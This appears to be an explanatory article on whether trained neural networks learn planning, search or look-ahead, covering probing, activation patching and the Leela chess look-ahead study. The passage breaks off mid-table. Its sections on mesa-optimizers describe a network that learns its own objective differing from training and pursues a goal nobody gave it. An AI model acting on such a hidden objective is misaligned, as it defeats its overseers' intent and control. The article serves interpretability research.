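# Learned planning and look-ahead inside trained neural networks

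## What planning, search and look-ahead mean, and how researchers look for them inside a network

Learned planning is planning that a neural network picks up in training, without anyone having programmed it to plan. Programmers usually write a machine's planning procedure by hand. The game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero, for example, pair a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries out many sequences of moves and favours those with good results. The network can still play without the algorithm, by receiving a position and returning a move. Since 2024, researchers have reported that some networks running without a search algorithm carry information about steps several moves or words ahead, and that this information affects what the network does next. The reports cover chess, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, mazes, and language models writing rhymed verse. Researchers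 disagree about what the findings mean, partly because "planning" has several senses and partly because every method of looking inside a network misses some things.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training. Leela Chess Zero, the chess network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), has 109 million weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high reward in a game. After that the weights usually stay fixed.

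The network calculates in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers at a given layer and position for a particular input are called activations. They differ from one chess position to the next, while the weights stay the same. A forward pass is a single run from input to output. It ends with a raw score, called a logit, for each possible move or next word, and the network converts these scores into probabilities.

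A language model has a separate set of activations for each position in the text, where a position is one token (a word or piece of a word). In Leela, the positions are the 64 squares of the board, and each square has its own activations at each of the 15 layers. A researcher can therefore look at the activations for one square after layer 10, change them, and see what happens. Researchers can read every activation in a network, which they can't do in a brain, but the activations aren't labeled, and most of the difficulty is in working out what they represent.

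### Planning and its neighbours

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) took for granted that the agent had a world model, a simulator of its environment that it could consult before acting. That rules out model-free agents by definition, since they have no built-in simulator. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to ask whether such an agent might plan all the same, so they loosened the requirement. A plan, for them, is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

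1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues' definition allows the agent to predict consequences in any way. It is close to older definitions. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision. It excludes "background planning" in reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its later habits.

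Look-ahead and search are related to planning but distinct from it. Look-ahead means using information about future steps to choose the present one, whether or not the network considers any alternative. Search means generating several candidate actions or routes, comparing them and picking one. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line of play in chess, and say they did not test whether the network compares different lines.

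A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the present situation straight to an action. In chess, for example, a network could learn to play knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, from how they look on the board, without representing the capture that follows. Amortised computation is work done during training and stored in the weights, so that little remains to work out when the network acts. The stored work may itself have been search. Leela's developers trained the version in the chess study on the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so it is unclear how much of its skill comes from those searches.

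### A maze, a table and a closed door

Suppose a maze has six rooms and an exit. A short route leads from the starting room through A and B to the exit, and a longer one goes through C, D and E. One program solves the maze with a table that stores one move for each room. Another uses a map, and before every move it lists the possible routes from its current room and chooses the shortest.

| Room | Stored table | Search, all doors open | Search, door from B to exit closed |
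|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A | C |
| A | B | B | Start |
| B | Exit | Exit | A |
| C | D | D | D |
| D | E | E | E |
| E | Exit | Exit | Exit |

With all doors open, the two programs make the same move in every room, so watching them cannot tell them apart. If the door between B and the exit is closed and the change is marked on the map, the searching program goes round through C, while the table program walks to A, then to B, and pushes at the closed door forever. The two still make the same moves in C, D and E, so a tester who started them in one of those rooms would notice no difference.

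The table may well have come from a search. Its maker could have run the searching program once from each room and written down the answers, which is the simplest form of amortised computation. The program that uses the table still does no searching when it acts.

The closed door is a good test for planning but not a decisive one, because programs that do not search can also go round it. The maze has seven doors, which can be open or closed in 128 combinations, and a table of 768 entries (128 combinations for each of six rooms) would pass every test that the searching program passes. A simpler fix is to add one rule, "if the door from B is closed, go to C first". This is a heuristic because it maps a feature of the present situation to a move without considering any route. A third program might trace the usual route in advance, find it blocked, and turn to C by default, which is look-ahead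 without search.

With 30 doors there are more than a billion combinations, so a table covering them all is implausible, and success in mazes unlike any in training is stronger evidence of planning. But heuristics don't have to grow with the maze, and a few dozen good ones may handle most of what a tester thinks to try. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Bush and colleagues started from the same worry. Sokoban agents of the kind they studied were already known to play better when given extra time before moving, which looks like planning, but another mechanism might produce the same improvement.

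### Probes, and why they need a baseline

Looking inside starts, as a rule, with a probe: a small classifier that learns to read a chosen piece of information from activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activations at one layer and position, and labels each example with the fact of interest, for instance the room the agent entered two moves later. The common form is linear. For each possible answer *k* the probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ, multiplies them with the activations *g* one by one, and adds up the products:

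score for answer *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score, and the researcher checks the predictions on examples the probe was not trained on.

High probe accuracy shows that the network contains the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but not that the network computed anything about the future. In the six-room maze with all doors open, the current room determines the whole remaining route, so a probe given only the current room would predict the move after next perfectly. So would a probe on any network that kept track of the room, including one that had memorised the table.

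A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because a probe can predict something the network has not learned to represent. Bush and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the raw Sokoban board, which shows how much a probe can read directly from the input, and counted only the margin over those probes as evidence about the network. Jenner and colleagues trained probes on a copy of the chess network with random weights, which shows how much a probe can work out for itself from features that training has not shaped. Those probes predicted the target square of a move two turns ahead with 15% accuracy, against 92% for probes on the trained network.

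There is another check, which comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave the probe a second task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

By this measure, a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one ranks below a probe that scores 90% and 30%. In their experiments on ELMo, an early language model, activations from one layer gave about the same accuracy at identifying parts of speech as random representations did, but with much higher selectivity. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer would have seemed no more informative than random representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports from this work that linear probes tend to be selective and non-linear ones tend not to be, so a powerful probe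 may succeed by memorising surface patterns.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, restates the point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. The best move in a chess position is computable from the position, so a powerful probe could find it even if the network had not computed it. A simple probe's success is evidence that the network has already done most of the computing. A linear probe's failure shows only that the probe could not read the fact where the researcher looked. The network may represent the fact elsewhere, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

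A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests on synthetic data in which probes extracted a property with high accuracy even though the network's task did not need it. In a study of planning, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that several language models carry readable information about a coming rhyme at the end of the preceding line, but that changing this information in most of them has almost no effect on the rhyme they produce. A probe is therefore a good way to find a candidate for a plan, but it can't show on its own that the network uses it.

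### Changing the activations

The remaining tools intervene on the network's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains these methods to non-specialists using two short prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again and overwrites one activation, at one layer and one position, with its stored counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the stored activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where that information is at each layer.

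In activation patching, the choice of the second prompt determines which parts of the network are identified. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that if the first prompt is about the Colosseum, patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the first prompt identifies the parts that process the language. Patching doesn't reveal the parts that process what the two inputs have in common. To find look-ahead, researchers therefore need pairs of nearly identical positions that differ in a detail that matters only several moves later. In the maze, the obvious pair is the same room with the far door open in one position and closed in the other.

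The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. The clean run uses the input with the right answer, and the corrupted run uses the altered input. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the right answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. If the output needs both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B alone is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, and corrupting only one appears harmless.

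Ablation is a blunter method that switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what depends on it. Some researchers substitute the component's average output, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. A large drop in performance shows that the network relies on the component, but not for what. An activation carries many facts at once, so a maze-solving network that fails after an ablation may have lost its plan or only its information about the walls. Comparing the result with similar ablations elsewhere narrows this down. A small drop is ambiguous too, because in some networks other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which these backups made up for about 70% of the missing contribution, so the ablation revealed only about 30% of it.

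Steering adds a vector *v* to the activations, multiplied by a strength α, to push the network towards a chosen representation:

new activation = old activation + α*v*

The vector may be a probe's weights for one answer, or the difference between the average activations in two kinds of case. Steering can therefore test a probe's result. If a probe's output is "the route goes through C", adding its vector for that answer should send the agent through C. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban, and repeated it with vectors of similar length from untrained probes, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt behaviour. They found that too small an α changes little and too large an α pushes the activations outside the range that training produced.

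A successful intervention proves that the vector influences the network's behaviour, but not that the vector has been labelled correctly. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may affect several features together or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. In the maze, a vector that sends the agent from the start to C might alter a stored route or simply favour the left-hand door. Telling these apart requires watching the later moves. If the vector altered the route, the agent should continue through D and E to the exit after the intervention has ended, whereas a bias towards one door gives no reason to expect that.

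### Measuring the effect in log odds

Interventions rarely flip an answer outright. More often they make it less probable, and the size of the drop needs a scale. Several of the studies use log odds. If the network gives a move probability *p*, the log odds are

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

with the natural logarithm. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. A fall of 1 takes the log odds to −1, which means odds of about 0.37 and a probability of 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. From the same starting point a fall of 1.5 leaves about 18%, and a fall of 1.88 leaves 13%.

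A drop of 1 in log odds takes a probability of 90% down to about 77%, but takes 99% down only to about 97%. Researchers use log odds because components of a network mostly add to or subtract from the scores that are converted into probabilities, and a given addition has a similar effect on log odds whatever else the network is doing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a score may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

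The choice of measure can change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the language model GPT-2 XL on factual questions and measured the effects both by probability and by the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. The last token of the subject's name stood out far more when they used probability. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by score difference. Score differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the network at random can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise computing several measures and checking the individual scores.

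### From the tools to the three conditions

Bush and colleagues turned their definition into a procedure. To test whether the agent forms plans, they probed for representations of future actions. They then steered those representations to see whether the plans influence behaviour. The evaluation condition is harder to test because none of the four tools detects it directly. Researchers can decode a route from the activations with a probe and use steering to show that the route matters, but both results would also hold for an agent that drew up one route by habit and followed it without checking where it led. For evidence of evaluation, Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan at successive moments and looked for cases in which a tempting but unworkable route gave way to a better one. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

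## Three views of what trained networks learn: search, shortcuts or narrow planning mechanisms

Researchers who accept the same probe and steering results can still disagree about the computation behind them, often because they have different expectations of what training produces. Some expect networks to learn search, because search works in situations that training never covered. Others expect stored shortcuts, because a network has to answer within a fixed number of steps. A more recent view is that language models do learn to plan, but through narrow mechanisms, each tied to a task that training rewarded.

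### Why training might favour search

The case for learned search predates most of the experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Training fits this definition because it searches for weights that score well, and they call it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also searches using an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one used in training.

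Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it, not how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. In the six-room maze, the program that compares routes on a map is an optimizer, but the program with the stored table, like the bottle cap, is not.

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument is that search generalises better in varied environments. They sketch it with a small model. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total effort *P* to spend, counted in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It can spend part of this, *f*(*x*), on building a network that does *x* bits of searching whenever it acts. The remainder goes into tuning the network's ready-made responses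 and has to stretch over all *N* situations. Each situation then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The network's own search counts in full every time, because it runs afresh in whatever situation comes up. To see the effect, let *P* be 10,000 and let *f*(*x*) be *x*² (both chosen only for illustration):

| Situations (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*) | Effort per situation with search | Effort per situation without |
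|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search is hardly worth building for ten situations, but with two hundred the system relies on it entirely. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its weak point is the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. Chess positions have a lot in common, so learning one good heuristic helps in millions of them.

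They also argued from simplicity. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and a list of every turn in one long maze is more complicated than a general procedure for solving mazes. A network trained on a single maze might therefore learn to solve any maze. By the same argument, they thought an agent trained to play chess well by plain reinforcement learning would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They considered recurrent networks, which can store intermediate results and go on computing, more likely to become mesa-optimizers than networks that make a single pass.

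Their paper also gives reasons why training might not produce a searcher. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on that game creates no pressure to learn search. Pressure to answer quickly favors doing the work during training instead of searching at run time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps and may never reach a search algorithm that helps only once most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues offered no example of a mesa-optimizer that had emerged in training, and expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their argument makes learned search plausible under certain conditions, but finding out whether a particular network learned it requires looking inside that network.

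### The argument from constant time

A language model spends about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that this alone shows such a model cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself. Their example is asking whether a theorem follows from a set of first-order logic statements. No procedure can settle every question of that kind in a limited time, yet the model answers "yes" or "no" after its usual fixed amount of work, so they conclude that it did not work the answer out. They believe it instead does approximate retrieval, which means assembling something that resembles the plans in its training text.

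Tests on planning puzzles support the shortcut view. Across a set of problems like those in planning competitions, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems without a worked example. When the names of the actions and objects were disguised, Claude 3 Opus solved none of the 600, and GPT-4's total fell from 210 to one. The disguise doesn't change the puzzle's logic or affect an ordinary planning program, and it shouldn't affect a system that works out the consequences of each action.

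Newer models have made part of this out of date. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, consistently finds close to the best plans in Blocksworld. The length of its reasoning grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as it would for a step-by-step procedure. But extra time doesn't guarantee success. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 63% of the problems in about 141 seconds each, while a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 took 160 seconds and solved 52%.

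Kambhampati and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that step-by-step prompting or training changes the original problem. A model that writes a thousand tokens before answering no longer answers in constant time. So the constant-time argument no longer supports the blanket claim that language models can't plan, but it still applies to a single forward pass, where any planning that the model doesn't write down has to begin.

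### Amortised optimisation and chess without search

The shortcut view has a more general form, which doesn't depend on language models being bad at anything. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, distinguished two ways of getting good answers. A direct optimizer works out the answer to each new problem when it meets it. If *s* is the situation, *a* an action and *U* a measure of how good the outcome is, it computes

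*a** = arg max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *s*)

An amortised optimiser is trained in advance on a large set of solved problems. Training finds weights φ that make the network's output *f*φ(*s*) as close as possible to the known solutions, and the computation this takes is spread over all later uses. Millidge argued that almost all of modern machine learning is amortised in this sense. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas an amortised player must train on millions of games, and its skill is limited by how well the network generalises from them.

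*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) has since applied the amortised approach to chess. It took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading search-based chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. It then trained transformers (the type of network behind language models, with a fixed number of layers) on the resulting 15.3 billion examples to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, a simple program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value. In fast games against humans on Lichess, the largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

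The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting every move right, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. It can't have reached that score by memorising positions.

Search still made a large difference. In a tournament among programs, the transformer was rated 2299 and its Stockfish teacher 2711, so Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% of the points against it. Leela's network was rated 2292 by itself and 2858 with a tree search of 400 simulations per move. The transformer also had trouble finishing won games. Its input was only the current board, and a checkmate in three moves and one in five both counted as a 100% chance of winning, so it could switch from one winning line to another and sometimes fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues had to let it use Stockfish in such positions.

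Ruoss and colleagues think their chess network learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based method of valuing positions, rather than merely to recognise patterns. They suggest that a transformer may carry out repeated steps of a calculation across its layers. When they varied depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, after which it stopped improving. These results fit their suggestion but are weak evidence for it, since deeper networks can also build better heuristics, and accuracy fell between two and four layers.

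A few lines of code outside the network compare the moves and pick the one with the highest value, which is a hand-written search one move deep. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a transformer from the Leela project, plays at grandmaster level without this search, choosing its move in one forward pass. Either such networks have learned something like a tree search, or chess needs less search than Hubinger and colleagues supposed, and we can't determine which from playing strength.

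### A bounded search is still a search

A fixed time limit rules out a search that continues until it finds the answer, but not one that goes as far as it can and then stops. Stockfish searched in this second way when it labelled the chess data, with 50 milliseconds for each move regardless of difficulty. Kambhampati and colleagues' theorem example shows that no system with a time limit can answer every such question correctly, and that includes Stockfish with a clock. If "principled reasoning" means guaranteed correctness, the constant-time argument succeeds, but it then gives little evidence about the method a network uses.

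Millidge thought it would be quite hard for a powerful mesa-optimizer to form inside a forward pass, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no support for branching. He said he was uncertain and that scaling might change this. A reader of the post's later version, *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs.

Experiments on small networks support the view that networks learn to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) gave transformers a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path. They traced the calculation and found that the networks search from every point at once. For each point, a layer stores the set of points reachable within some number of steps, and the next layer merges these sets to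 reach further. For example, if 5 is reachable from 3 and 3 is reachable from 1, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1.

Suppose the doors of the six-room maze open only towards the exit, and the door from B is closed. The set for A contains B and never grows. The set for C starts as D, then gains E and, after another merge, the exit. A network that compares the two sets goes to C, even though it has stored no rule about the closed door.

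The distance such a procedure can search grows quickly with network depth. In the construction analysed in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a few layers do preparatory work and each remaining layer doubles the distance covered, so a six-layer network can search 8 steps and a sixteen-layer network 8,192. The construction determines only whether the goal is within that distance, which is not enough to choose the shortest of several routes.

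Randomly generated graphs rarely require a network to look more than a step or two ahead, and the networks Saparov and colleagues trained on them did badly when the goal was five steps away. Networks learned to search only when the researchers built training data in which heuristics didn't help. Even then, a network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out intermediate steps solved the problem. A network can therefore search within a single pass, at least if it is small and has ideal training data, but training won't produce search if a simpler method scores as well.

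### Planning learned in pieces

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found only limited planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One might expect this, because very few passages in language models' training text reward looking far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning if it internally represents a later word, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between to lead up to it (backward planning). The models did this in some simple tasks, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" was coming, but showed little backward planning when completing rhyming couplets.

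Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities rather than a unified planning mechanism. Whether a model plans in a given task depends on the model's size, the task's complexity, how often the task came up in training, and how much it affected the training loss. A small model may learn to plan for "an" but never learn to plan a couplet, because planning for "an" improves its predictions more and it lacks the capacity for both. They suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after simpler ways of improving run out.

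The usual training method may further weaken the pressure to plan. When a language model trains on existing text, it sees the correct preceding words at every step, whatever it would have written itself. If it fails to foresee "accountant" and would have written "a", the text still supplies "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen think this may encourage planning more strongly.

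The search and narrow-mechanism views differ on what happens as a network learns more tasks. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about simplicity, a network trained on many tasks should at some point learn one general procedure because it is simpler than many specialized ones. In Hanna and Ameisen's account, larger models instead acquire more planning mechanisms, with the common ones appearing first. They did find a shared pattern, in which features for the planned word activate others that adjust the words before it, but the mechanisms for "an" and for couplets were distinct. Their evidence covers one family of fairly small models, so it can't rule out a general mechanism in larger ones.

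### Where the views part

Four questions separate the three views, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Are future steps computed and used, or only decodable? A successful probe leaves this open. The definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore asks for more than a readable future word: the representation must also influence the words that come before it. A network built on shortcuts may have the readable word without the influence.

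2. Are alternatives compared and revised? The learned-search view needs a network that considers several options and drops the worse ones. Look-ahead along a single line of play doesn't make a network an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Narrow mechanisms could go either way, since a small planning circuit might weigh two options or might only ever have one.

3. Does the ability survive outside training conditions? An amortised player should get worse as problems move away from its training data, and renaming the blocks in Blocksworld was a test of this. But the bounded search in Saparov and colleagues' networks also broke down, a few steps beyond the distances they had trained on. Failure on problems that are merely deeper is thus weak evidence of a shortcut, and failure when only the names change is much stronger. On the piecemeal view, an ability should carry over to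 new examples of the same task but not to other tasks.

4. Does it serve a goal that governs behaviour? Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Put it among blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, and it might head skilfully for the red objects, in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Another reader of Millidge's post cautioned that learned heuristics can also look goal-directed without any search behind them, so behaviour alone won't settle this either. A representation of "accountant" controls a word or two. To call a network a mesa-optimizer, as some have called the Sokoban network, one would have to find an objective inside it by which it scores its options.

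## Does a chess network work out future moves?

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues published the first evidence that a strong game-playing network had learned to look ahead within a single forward pass. Earlier studies had found similar algorithms only in small networks trained on simple tasks for research. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine built to win games. They left out its tree search and examined only the policy network, which takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move. A Lichess bot that used only a slightly smaller version of this network reached ratings above 2600, which is weaker than the best humans but far stronger than most amateurs.

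### How Leela gets from a position to a move

Leela keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in each of its 15 layers. Attention heads do part of this updating by copying information between squares. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information flows from one square to another. Each layer has 24 heads, for a total of 360. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give about 95 million for the same model.

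After the last layer, the score of a move depends on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its target square). The network computes a list of numbers for each square, multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store each future move on the squares that move involves, so they looked for it there.

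The training target comes from the tree search. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the search repeatedly walks down the tree of possible continuations, and in each position it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gives it. *N*(*a*) counts the visits to the move, *N* counts the visits to all moves in that position, and *c* sets the weight on exploring. Moves with a high *P*(*a*) get early visits, and moves with a high *Q*(*a*) get most of the later ones. Training then adjusts the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, the target for that move is 75%.

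This target covers only the move to play now. If the network also represents later moves, it does so because representing them helps it predict that move or the result of the game.

### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which Leela probably had to look ahead, and didn't claim that it does so in every position. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Below, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

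They then ran a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters and discarded a puzzle as too easy if this weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line. They also discarded puzzles where the full network gave any of those moves less than 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle can't be expected to represent the right continuation. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was close to forced and the third move was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and didn't adjust them to improve later results.

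The researchers created altered positions for activation patching by generating a few hundred variants of each puzzle, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a variant only if it made the full network's probability for the winning move fall below 10% and lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2. They also dropped variants that clearly improved the player's position, since these often just offered a better move, such as taking a free queen. From the rest, they chose the variant that changed the weak network's output least. Using the weak network this way filtered out obvious changes and left those that only a stronger player would react to.

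Leela normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, so Jenner and colleagues would have had to invent a history for every variant. Instead, they trained it a little further to play from the current position alone, and this did not weaken its play.

### The target square of the third move

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on this puzzle and on an altered position that differs from it on h6. They copied activations from the altered run into the puzzle run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the knight move fell.

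In an early layer the largest drop came from h6, as expected, since the two inputs differ there. In the middle layers it came from h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers it came from g6, where the network reads the score of the knight move. So in the middle layers, the choice of a knight move depends heavily on a square that the knight move doesn't involve.

The same sequence appeared on average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, which divides the odds by about 6.6. For comparison, the researchers took the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle (leaving out the altered square and the first move's target). Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which divides the odds by about 1.7. This is a demanding comparison because the third move's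 target was chosen in advance, while the other square was picked in each puzzle for having the largest effect.

The second move's target square didn't stand out in the same way, and neither did the squares that pieces leave. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network gives it no reason to rate the first move lower.

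### Attention heads that link later moves to earlier ones

If h4 matters in layer 10 and g6 matters at the end, some part of the network has to move information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that one, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the knight puzzle would be from h4 to g6.

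They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so such a large effect from one of them is strong evidence for this route. But most puzzles showed a smaller drop, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

L12H12 brings information back from a later move. Another experiment tested whether the network also works out what that move would achieve. Some heads have weights that match the moves of one kind of piece. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by eye. They then stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from that move's target square. If the third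 move was a rook move to h4, they blocked the rook heads from passing anything on from h4, except to the rook's current square, so that the move itself remained available.

Jenner and colleagues ran this test on puzzles whose winning line continues after the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is their hardest result to explain without the network calculating future moves, because the piece isn't on that square yet. The heads also have ordinary uses, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

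### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching shows that the third move's square matters, but not that the network encodes which move it is. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 computes its weights. The probe starts from the first move's target square, *t*, which anyone can read off the network's output, and gives every square *y* on the board a score:

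score(*y*) = (*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*ₜ) + *c*

Here *h*ᵧ and *h*ₜ are the activations on the two squares, and the probe learns *U*, *V* and *c*. It predicts that the third move lands on the square with the highest score. Another probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

On puzzles held back from its training, the probe's accuracy rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on the copy of Leela with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues later used the original network, with its history of past positions, and obtained 90% on 23,601 solved puzzles selected by the same criteria.

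The random network is a weaker baseline than it might seem, though, because the gap between 15% and 92% reflects everything Leela learned in training, including any knowledge of which tactical patterns go together. If a network recognised a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate as one familiar pattern, the square of the rook move could be decoded from it without any look-ahead. A fairer comparison would use a trained network that plays well from patterns and is known not to look ahead, but nobody has a confirmed example of one.

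### Five and seven moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of longer lines, which are the player's third and fourth. It sorts the puzzles by the pattern of their target squares, numbering each new square in order of appearance. The knight puzzle is type 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a different square.

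The type turned out to matter a great deal. L12H12 was the most important head for type 112, especially when the line ended in checkmate, as it does in the knight puzzle. For types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Across longer lines Cruz found a regularity in how much the last of three consecutive moves counts:

| Three consecutive target squares | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square |
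|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
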